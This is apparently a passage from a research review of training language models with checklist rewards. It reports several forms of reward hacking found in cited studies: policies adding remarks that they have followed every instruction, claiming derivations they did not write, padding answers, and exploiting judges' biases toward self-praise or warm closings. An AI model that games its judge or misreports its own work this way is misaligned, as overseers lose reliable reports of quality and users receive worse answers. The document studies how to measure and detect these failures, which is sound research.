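- A user asked for help polishing a self-introduction for graduate school and supplied the full text. The learned items favored four suggestions for improving it over the revised text, because the suggestions had a clear bullet structure. The human checklist had an item requiring a revised self-introduction instead of an analysis.
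- A user pasted 29 numbers without labels. The learned items favored a confident calculation of doubtful accuracy over a question about what the numbers meant.
- A user wanted a set of grades combined. The learned items favored an answer with neat subtotals for each module, although nobody could have derived those subtotals from the numbers supplied.

In each case, the favored answer looks more finished but helps the user less. The bank has no item that checks whether the answer performed the task. Its coding items have a similar bias, since 118 of the 159 concern format, such as whether the code is in a marked block. The developers report that well-formatted but broken code could beat working code that looked less tidy.

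The learned weights also account for much of the method's success. When the developers kept the same six items but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%, not far above the 59.0% for checklists that the judge wrote itself. This suggests that the method learned more about which signs of quality predict the preferred answer than about how to state what each user wanted. The preference pairs came from HelpSteer3, one of the benchmarks Zhang and colleagues used to build RubricBench. The developers removed overlapping text, but the method may still have benefited from learning the preferences of similar annotators.

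The human-written checklists had faults too. One user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The checklist gave credit for completeness, so it favored a longer reply that added unrequested topics such as language practice. On a prompt for a light novel, the result depended on whether the answer named a specific breakfast item, and the checklist failed to identify the better story.

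Neither source got the remaining 42 pairs right. The developers attribute 18 of these to taste, with no verifiable criterion. A better task description would not have helped with those 18, because whose taste the answer has to suit can't be inferred from the instruction.

### When checklists help a judge

Furuhashi and colleagues view the checklist items themselves more favorably, but also found that checklists help only sometimes. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways, and eight models used them to judge answers. Each model first judged every case ten times without a checklist. The researchers then compared using checklists for every case with using them only where those ten verdicts disagreed.

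When judges chose between two answers, the selective approach made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, but it made no significant difference when they rated single answers from 1 to 5. No method of writing checklists was consistently best. Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist when comparing answers.

*Support Vector Rubrics* reports that GPT-OSS-120B, acting as a judge, averaged 87.0% without a checklist and 78.5% with its own across twelve parts of three general benchmarks. The prompt limited the judge to the items on the list, so it could not penalise a fault that the list didn't mention. Furuhashi and colleagues instead had the judge go through the items and then give a verdict on the whole answer. Checklist rewards that add up the item verdicts with a fixed formula are closer to the setup in *Support Vector Rubrics*.

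Furuhashi and colleagues also removed items one at a time and checked whether the smallest judge's scores moved closer to human scores. In checklists that had reduced agreement with people, they did so for about 40% of the items, though mostly by a small amount.

When the researchers read a sample of these harmful items, they considered over 85% usable. Of the usable ones, 77% overlapped with items that people had written. An item can therefore be a reasonable requirement and still lower a judge's agreement with human scores. One reason is that the human scores are inconsistent. On the easier half of InFoBench, the three experts' ratings correlated at only 0.35.

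In a manual comparison on InFoBench, 104 of 158 generated items had a human counterpart, a much greater overlap than in RubricBench. Items that only the model wrote often covered important points the instruction left unstated, while items that only people wrote tended to check the format. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. InFoBench's instructions spell out many of their requirements, and Furuhashi and colleagues counted items as equivalent if they meant the same thing, such as two questions about whether a letter has around 250 words. RubricBench has harder instructions and a stricter matching rule. Together, the two studies suggest that generators write reasonable items and cover plain requests fairly well, but often miss the decisive requirement when a request is unusual, infeasible or unclear.

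### Learning from a user's history

More careful annotators would not solve the problem of personal preferences, because outside annotators cannot see a particular user's preferences either, as Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*. Their method, PARL, infers checklist items from things the user has already written.

PARL's generator reads a sample of the user's past texts and proposes checklist items about style, structure and content. A judge checks each item against every text in the sample, and PARL discards items that the texts don't meet consistently, including those that describe only one text.

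The remaining items may still describe good writing in general. To make them specific to the user, Qiu and colleagues train the generator with reinforcement learning. The reward compares another text by the same user, $y$, with several imitations by models, $y_i$:

$$\Gamma = \prod_i \sigma\left(\kappa\left[S(y) - S(y_i)\right]\right).$$

$S$ is the average score on the checklist, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and κ controls how sharply the reward responds to a difference. Because the terms are multiplied, the reward is high only if the user's text clearly beats every imitation. One version of the method, PARL-A, also multiplies by $S(y)$, so the user's text has to score well in absolute terms too, while PARL-B uses only the comparison.

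When Qiu and colleagues left out the comparison and rewarded the generator only for items that the user's text met, it learned to write items so lenient that nearly every product review passed, including all the imitations.

The method was tested on product reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. A text passed only if it met every item on the user's checklist. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the user's own texts passed than the most successful imitation did.

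| Task | Prompted 8B model | Prompted 235B model | PARL-A | PARL-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| Reddit posts | −0.7 | +0.4 | +7.8 | +3.6 |
| News headlines | −1.2 | −2.2 | +1.8 | +5.4 |

Even a model with 235 billion parameters, when only prompted for personal checklist items, produced items that barely separated users from their best imitators. Training improved on this, but the margins are still small, partly because the best imitators had themselves been trained on users' writing. PARL-A's checklists easily separated users' reviews from those of an 8-billion-parameter model without that training, passing 93% of the users' reviews and 27% of the model's.

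The experiment measures whether a text resembles the user's writing, which is only part of what the user may want. Someone who writes rambling emails may want a model's help to write a shorter one, but a checklist based on their past writing would penalise the shorter email. It is also hard to tell from a tenant's product reviews how they want to deal with their landlord. Qiu and colleagues tested the items only as a way to evaluate texts, so it remains unclear how a policy trained on them would behave.

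### Asking the user

A more direct method is to ask the user about unstated preferences. ARCANE, a system described by Chen and colleagues, does this through dialogue and turns the preferences into checklist items, which can change when the preferences do, without retraining the model. For the landlord email, asking about tone and about when the tenant will be home would yield two items that no generator could reliably infer from the instruction.

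This is harder to do for training data, because the people who wrote the tens of thousands of recorded prompts are usually no longer available to answer questions. If the generator detects that the interest rate is missing, a developer can still reward the policy for asking the user, with an item such as "asks for the interest rate". Such items have to be specific to the request, because a policy that earned credit for asking a question every time would also question users who had already given all the needed information.

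## When the judge credits items the answer does not meet

Even a complete checklist gives the wrong reward if the judge credits items that the answer doesn't meet. Training can multiply these errors because it makes the answers that benefit from them more common.

### A weak and a strong training judge

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this growth in four training runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. Each run trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using checklists from RubricHub. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B. The other training settings were identical, so the judge is the most likely cause of any difference between the two runs in a field, though with only one run per judge in each field, chance could also play a part.

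The reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They graded answers from every stage of training, using the prompt given to the training judge.

To choose the training judges, Mahmoud and colleagues had several models grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each field, then compared the verdicts with the panel's majority vote. The table gives percentages of all verdicts.

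| Judge | Agrees, medicine | Agrees, science | Wrongly credits, medicine | Wrongly credits, science | Wrongly rejects, medicine | Wrongly rejects, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

All three judges credited items the answer didn't meet more often than they rejected items it did meet, and the weaker judges did so by a wide margin. GPT-4o-mini is still a realistic choice because it costs much less to run than GPT-OSS-120B.

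The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 item verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies met and unmet items. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, within the range of agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B did as well as the panel members on this test, scoring about 80 in both fields.

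GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only three to seven points behind the panel members. This small gap is weak evidence that the cheaper judge would work nearly as well in training, because the experts had graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Neither model had trained against any of these judges, whereas a policy in training can spend hundreds of steps learning what its judge rewards.

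### The exploitation rate

A rising score from the training judge can come from better answers, from more judge errors, or from both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at items the policy had just started to get credit for. They saved the policy every 25 training steps, had it answer the same 300 test prompts in each field, and computed

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\, N_t\, J_t}{\sum w\, N_t},$$

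where the sums run over every item for every test prompt and $w$ is the item's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the item at checkpoint $t$ but did not credit it at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. $J_t$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject the item. $E_t$, the exploitation rate, is therefore the weighted share of newly credited items that the whole panel rejects.

Suppose that at one checkpoint, the training judge credits the landlord email only with mentioning the heating. At the next checkpoint, it also credits the request (weight 100), the mention of Friday (80) and the subject line (20). If all three reference judges find no request in the email but accept the other two items, the exploitation rate is 100/200, or 50%. The measure is conservative, because an item that only two of the three reject doesn't count as wrongly credited.

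With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The better judge greatly reduced the problem, but the panel still rejected a sizeable share of the items the policy newly got credit for.

At the first comparison, when the policy had hardly changed, 39% and 63% of GPT-4o-mini's new credits were already wrong by the panel's standard. The later increases of 26 and 12 percentage points are therefore better evidence of an effect of training than the final values.

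The rate leaves out items that kept their credit from one checkpoint to the next, so the final values also don't mean that 65% or 75% of all credited items are wrong. Once a policy stops improving, few new credits reflect real progress, and more come from borderline items whose verdict varies from answer to answer. This could raise the rate even if the policy learned no new way to mislead the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a simpler "overclaim fraction", which counts every item that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects.

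The reference scores support the same account without this complication. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In the science run, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36, then slipped to 0.35. The training judge's scores kept rising throughout. Most of the real improvement came in the first half of training, and the later gains appeared almost entirely in the training judge's scores.

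Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel rated the larger policies' answers as better, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so a more capable policy did not make up for a weak judge.

### The check on HealthBench

Both the exploitation rate and the reference score depend on the same three judges and on generated checklists. As a further check, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the two medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians had written the checklists and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

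| Training step | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues write that it lost 25% of its gain, but the loss is about 19% based on their own scores. They also write that the other policy improved through the final checkpoint, but it levelled off from about step 300.

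The decline is real but modest, and even the final policy trained with the weak judge scored well above the untrained model. In this experiment, the second half of training with the weak judge was mostly wasted. But HealthBench also uses checklists, and all four policies looked much worse in comparisons made without one.

### Three kinds of error

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited an item and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the item and all four judges' explanations, then wrote a sentence explaining the training judge's mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted these sentences into three main kinds of error, and a smaller model assigned each case to one of them. GPT-5.4 had instructions to leave out the topic, so the published descriptions are abstract. The examples in the table are invented.

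| Kind of error | Share of cases | Item | What the email contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound item | 36.0% | Asks for the heating to be repaired before Friday | A request for the repair, with no date |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Asks the landlord to repair the heating | A remark that the flat is cold and guests are coming |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Says the heating has been off since Monday | A general complaint about problems with the heating |

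In nearly all errors of the first kind, the item had two or more conditions and the answer met only some of them. In the rest, the item required a certain number of things and the answer gave fewer. The second kind also includes answers that make a recommendation without the explanation the item requires. The third includes answers that substitute a related idea, such as asking the landlord to inspect the heating when the item requires asking for a repair.

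The judge's most common error was crediting an item when the answer met only part of it, even though the grading prompt explicitly told it to require every condition. Telling a judge to be strict is evidently not enough to prevent this. Splitting compound items would remove many of these errors but might lose the connection between their parts.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many items as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both judges and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of checking items with a language model, and that training produces more of the same errors rather than new kinds. The similar mix could also be partly due to the method. One model described all the errors and another sorted them into a fixed set of categories, so a new trick found by the policy might still be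 placed in an old category.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

Some policies learn to tell the judge that their answers meet the checklist. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was being trained to follow complicated instructions. In early experiments, the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave them credit.

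Their all-or-nothing reward made such remarks especially valuable. A sentence that convinces the judge that the answer meets every item can raise the reward from 0 to 1. Under partial credit, it would add only the weight of the items the answer fails.

In response, He and colleagues added two items to every checklist, one requiring a clean answer without oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation, and one requiring that the last sentence not be cut off. They also trained a better judge, using answers that human experts had graded item by item with an explanation for each verdict. They first trained the judge, also a Llama 4 Maverick model, to imitate these explanations and verdicts on about 5,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, rewarding the judge for the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'.

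Imitation training raised the judge's agreement with experts on new answers from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.656, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.728. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 on the same test. An organisation that can pay for expert verdicts can therefore train a weak judge to match a good reasoning model, but both still disagree with experts fairly often.

He and colleagues say that the two added items fully solved the problem in their experiments. Their evidence is an example of answers with and without the items, and they don't count the self-praising answers. The fix also depends on the same judge that the remarks had misled, and it covers only tricks that the developers had already noticed. Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback had used the same kind of fix, an added item against overviews.

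The full pipeline raised the share of AdvancedIF prompts on which the policy met every expert-written item from 51.4% to 58.1%, as judged by o3-mini. On IFEval, which checks answers with programs, the score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0, though there was little room for improvement. Training with partial credit reached only 53.6% on AdvancedIF. He and colleagues suggest that an imperfect judge makes partial credit noisier. But the benchmark counts only answers that meet every item, which favours a policy trained on the all-or-nothing reward.

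#### How common the claims can become

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this behaviour can spread. It compared two ways of preparing a policy for reinforcement learning on RubricHub's science questions. In the baseline, a 32-billion-parameter teacher model saw each checklist and wrote answers to score as highly as possible, and the policy learned to imitate them. In the paper's method, the policy wrote the answers, and the teacher, which could see the checklist, supplied its probabilities for each next token as a guide. Both policies then trained on checklist scores from the judge Qwen3-32B.

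After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale words and phrases flagged 75.2% of the baseline's answers, and 1.7% of the other policy's, for mentioning the checklist or describing their own correctness, structure or length. One prompt asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. The baseline's answer stated that it had derived the distribution, that the argument was factual and that the text ran to at least 7,000 words. It received the full score of 1.0, while the other policy's answer, which contained actual formulas, received 0.648.

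The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with an added instruction not to give credit merely for claims of correctness or compliance. The baseline's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Only flagged answers were regraded, so their scores must have fallen by about 0.57 on average. The other policy's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is weak evidence that its answers were sound. Only 1.7% of them were flagged, so regrading could hardly have changed the average, and it would have missed any trick that the search terms didn't cover.

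The collapse may also be specific to that run, checkpoint or judge. In the main comparison in *OPD Before RL*, GPT-4o-mini had to quote the passage that met each item about content, and the researchers checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. Under this procedure, the baseline scored 0.815 with a 7-billion-parameter policy, close to the other method's 0.829. Requiring quotations is also an appealing safeguard because a judge that has only inferred a request from a remark about the cold will have trouble quoting one.

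The paper suggests that the habit of claiming compliance began before reinforcement learning. The teacher was instructed not to mention the checklist, but its answers may still have contained such claims alongside real content. The policy would have copied both, and reinforcement learning would then have favoured the claims because they are easier to produce than a derivation. In a separate baseline run, where the researchers removed the instruction to maximise the score, the policy instead learned to write outlines of answers, which the judge also credited.

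### Adding a known bias to the reward

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's biases a policy is exploiting or when it started doing so. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training environment with a bias they choose, which they describe in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They note that several papers, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), had already reported exploits such as flattery, self-praise and padding.

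CHERRL uses two judges. One grades the answer against the checklist as usual, which gives the clean score. The other only looks for a particular feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer with a clean score of 0.6 that praises itself earns 1.1, more than a perfect answer that doesn't. Because the two scores are separate, the researchers can see when the reward rises without any improvement in the clean score.

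The clean score still comes from a language model, with whatever biases that model has. Two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, for following instructions, and HealthBench, for medical conversations. They tried four biases on each dataset: particular words, a warm or reassuring closing, self-praise, and a fixed structure, which on VerInstruct meant dividing the answer into three parts. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges.

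They date the start of hacking to when the average reward exceeds the average clean score by some threshold and the feature appears in a minimum share of the highest-scoring answers. Since any thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most common resulting step as the start. The table also gives the range across all 12.

| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
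|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The policy took about seven times as long to start exploiting self-praise as to start exploiting warm closings, although both earned the same bonus. A developer who checks for hacking only early in training could miss the kinds that appear later.

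### Why the policy finds some biases sooner

Wang and colleagues attribute the different onsets to how often each feature appears in good answers early on. They measure this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking begins. The odds of a feature are the share of answers that have it divided by the share that don't. The odds ratio divides the odds among successful answers, those with a clean score above 0.5, by the odds among the rest.

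If a feature appears in 20% of successful answers, its odds among them are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If it appears in a third of unsuccessful answers, its odds among those are 0.5, and the odds ratio is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. A ratio below 1 means that the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

Rewarding good answers makes a feature with a high odds ratio more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often. If the ratio is low, the same training makes the feature less common, and the policy takes longer to learn that the feature is rewarded. Within each dataset, the order of the onsets fits this explanation exactly, running from the feature with the highest odds ratio to the one with the lowest.

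There are only six runs, though, and the odds ratios depend on how many initial steps are included. Over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the ratio is 1.01 for the fixed structure on VerInstruct and 0.78 for particular words on HealthBench. This reverses the order of the two ratios, even though hacking with the words began 210 steps before hacking with the structure. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is. A policy that almost never praises itself has few chances to learn that self-praise is rewarded, whatever the quality of the answers that contain it.

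Hacking also began sooner when the bonus was larger. When the bonus was for particular words on HealthBench, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. Real judges' biases may be smaller than any of these, in which case hacking would probably take longer to appear than it did in CHERRL.

#### After the onset

Once the policy had found a bias, it usually exploited it quickly. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The exception was the fixed structure on VerInstruct. When asked directly to produce each feature, the untrained model succeeded in only 66% of attempts for the structure, compared with 95% to 100% for the other three. A larger bonus did not speed up this spread, so the structure was probably hard for a small model to write.

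Hacking also made the policies less capable. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, a policy trained on VerInstruct without an added bias scored 33.3, and those trained with a bias scored between 23.7 and 27.3, all below the original model's 31.7. On HealthBench, the policy trained without a bias scored 47.4, and those trained with one scored between 36.1 and 44.4. Self-praise did the most harm on both datasets, even though the policy discovered it last.

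On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, some of the biased policies lost little or nothing. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge favors the same features. If so, a general comparison judged by another model may not reveal reward hacking.

#### Two settings without hacking

No hacking appeared in two of the eight settings (warm closings on VerInstruct and the fixed structure on HealthBench). In both, the reward and the clean score stayed close throughout training. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features are so rare in those tasks that the policy seldom produced them, so training had little chance to reinforce them. They think hacking might appear with much longer training, but they didn't test this.

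A biased judge is therefore not enough to cause reward hacking. The policy also has to produce the feature the judge favors at least occasionally before training can reinforce it. This fits the suggestion in *OPD Before RL* that imitating a teacher can give a model a habit that reinforcement learning later amplifies. It also means that a run without hacking doesn't show that the judge is sound, because another policy, or the same one with more training, might exploit its weakness.

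### Detecting it from the policy's own probabilities

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three powerful judges at every checkpoint, which many developers can't afford. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which uses no judge. It compares how the policy writes without the checklist, as in training, with how it writes when given the checklist.

The calculation has four steps:

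1. Put the checklist in the policy's instructions, and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. For each answer, compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to it with the checklist in view. This is the logarithm of the probability of each token, averaged over the answer.
3. Compute the same average for the same answer with the checklist removed.
4. Subtract the first average from the second, and take the mean over all answers.

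The result is normally negative, because an answer the policy writes with the checklist is less likely when the checklist is removed. The gap shrinks toward zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without seeing the checklist. If the policy instead learns tricks that fool the judge, its normal answers stop getting closer to the ones it writes with the checklist, and the gap stops closing.

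In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap peaked partway through training and then stalled or reversed with the weak judges, but kept closing to the end with the strong ones. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training judge's score always peaked at or next to the final checkpoint, so it gave no warning.

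The timing is more convincing than the correlations, because both measures rise early in training and flatten later, and any two curves of that shape will correlate strongly. Stopping on time also had little practical benefit. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across the three policy sizes, the checkpoint at the gap's peak scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the best checkpoint by the panel's score. The checkpoint that the training judge scored highest was 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best.

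The method would fail if the answers written with the checklist in view also got worse during training, because the gap could then close without any improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in both weak-judge runs, and the quality of those answers held steady. Longer answers don't explain the results either. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong judge, yet the gap closed less with the weak judge.

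In the same check, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on the medical prompts when it could see the checklist, while the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without it. The model could already meet most of the items when told what they were, so training mainly had to teach it to anticipate them. Training with the weak judge made only limited progress on this.

The gap doesn't show which items the policy is exploiting or how. Computing it also requires the policy's probabilities, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. More fundamentally, the gap is defined with writing to the checklist as the goal, so it can't show when the checklist itself steers the policy toward the wrong behavior.

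### Detecting it from training logs

Wang and colleagues instead have a language model investigate the training records. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent receives the prompts, the checklists, the policy's answers and the total reward at each step. It isn't given the clean score or told which bias the researchers added.

The agent can read answers, run statistical checks, write its own analysis programs and keep notes on its hypotheses. It typically compares answers from early and late in training, looks for a feature that has become more common, and then narrows down when it spread. It reports the training step at which hacking began, with evidence.

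The best version, running on Qwen3.5-plus, placed the onset within the reference range in four of the six runs and five and six steps too early in the other two. Measured against the single most common onset step, its errors totaled 120 steps over the six runs, an average of 20. The fixed structure on VerInstruct accounted for 82 of those steps, and the reference range there is so wide that it is easier to hit. A search cost about five cents.

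General-purpose coding agents given the same records also noticed hacking in every run, but their errors totaled between 198 and 420 steps. A simpler monitor read the policy's reasoning and answers from 16 points in training, one point at a time, and raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Giving it the rewards as well didn't help. A friendly closing looks harmless in a single answer, and a monitor can only tell that the policy has begun to add one everywhere by comparing answers over time.

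The agent was better at identifying when the hacking started than what the hacking was. In the run that rewarded particular words on HealthBench, it reported that answers were getting longer, though it cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence. In the run with warm closings, it reported padding with self-commentary. A developer who acted on these labels might write a checklist item against the wrong behaviour.

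The largest limit is that Wang and colleagues tested the agent only on the six runs in which hacking occurred. They left out their two runs without hacking, so the agent's rate of false alarms is unknown. Each run also had a single added bias that left an obvious trace, such as a repeated phrase. The most common errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs leave no such trace, because an answer that meets half of a compound item contains no particular phrase that a detector could count.

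## When the items are met and the answer is worse

A policy can also raise its checklist score without misleading the judge, by meeting the items and neglecting whatever they leave out. This probably happened in the early experiments of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, where the policy sometimes wrote overviews instead of responses.

For the landlord email, an overview might read "A short, courteous note about the broken heating, to go out before guests arrive on Friday." Using the original five-item list, a careful judge could agree that this mentions the heating, mentions Friday, is polite and stays under 120 words. Only the subject line is missing, so the overview scores 280/300, or 0.93, the same as the email that asks for the repair. Judge error may also have contributed to the real failures, because a lenient judge could accept a promise to explain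 something as an explanation.

The developers added an item against overviews and excess material to every checklist. Sun and colleagues had solved a similar problem in 2023, with a reward model that follows written instructions, by always including three hand-picked instructions. The added item has the maximum weight of 100, but the other five items on the dyspraxia list add up to 420, so an overview that met all five would still score 420 out of 520, or 0.81. The item may be enough in preference training, where it only has to rank a real response above an overview, but it gives less protection when every sampled answer has the same fault.

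### Judging with and without the checklist

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this kind of failure with the medical policy they had trained using the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. Their three reference judges assessed each pair of answers once with the checklist and once without it. Without the checklist, the judges saw each pair in both orders and rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

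The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 prompts, and the winner was the same on only 28% of these. The same three models judged both ways, so a weak judge can't explain the disagreement.

The table gives the average ratings without the checklist. The last column gives the changes Mahmoud and colleagues found when they repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

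| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The trained model's answers covered more but were worse in most other respects. These ratings aren't fully independent, because a judge that marks an answer down for padding may also mark it down for relevance.

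Across the four training runs, the overall rating fell less when the training judge was stronger. In medicine it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the best of these runs, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons judged without the checklist.

The result was much closer on HealthBench, where the checklist-free judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of the 718 prompts on which both methods had a majority winner. The policy trained with checklists in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* even improved on Arena-Hard, where the judge also has no checklist. Its checklists were shorter than RubricHub's and included the item against excess, and it learned from pairs scored before training began. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

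### Listing contents and listing errors

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in what the checklists reward. They had a language model sort the 12,956 items on 500 checklists by what the judge must check. Items that check whether something is present carried 90.2% of the weight, items that check whether something is absent carried 8.6%, and the rest were unclassified. The table shows how often answers met each kind of item before and after training.

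| Kind of item | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Makes only true statements (absence) | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specific (absence) | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

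The largest gain was in safety warnings, which a policy can often supply with a stock sentence about seeing a doctor. Items that require a specific fact improved much less. An answer has to state that fact correctly to meet the item, but the item doesn't penalise false statements about anything else.

The weights give a rough idea of the incentive. The untrained model met 36.2% of the items requiring true statements. Those items held 3.6% of the weight, so failing all of them would have lowered its score by only about 1.3 points out of 100. The improvement on presence items added about 13 points.

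Checklists tend to check for required content rather than errors, partly because errors are harder to list. A good answer has a limited number of important points, and a checklist generator can take most of them from a reference answer. It has no comparable source for errors. An email to the landlord could include an invented lease clause, earlier promise, sick child or legal deadline, and no list can name every possible invention in advance. One broad item, such as "makes no false claim", would cover them all, but the judge would then have to find and check every claim in the email. To verify that the email says the heating has been off since Monday, the judge has to find only one sentence.

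During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 of the prompts at eight stages of training. They compared each answer only with answers to the same prompt at other stages, because difficult prompts tend to have both lower scores and more errors, which would hide the effect of training. Answers that met more presence items were longer (correlation 0.53) and made more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of absence items met was almost unrelated to length.

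This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, even if neither causes the other. Quality could also fall while the score rises because easy items make up for missing important ones. A direct test would train policies on the same prompts with different shares of absence items, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest experiments of this kind.

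### A theorem about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) argues formally that optimising an incomplete objective damages what it omits. The paper models a person who values $L$ attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only $J < L$ of them. The person always prefers more of every attribute, and the objective always rises with each attribute it includes. The attributes compete for a limited resource, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ increases with every attribute. Each attribute $s_i$ also has a minimum value $b_i$.

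Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it would not have reached the best state.

Ending at the floor need not be a disaster, but the second theorem shows that it can be one if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, for any level of utility, however low, complete optimisation leaves the person at or below that level if an omitted attribute's floor is low enough. This holds whichever attributes the designer includes, as long as at least one is missing.

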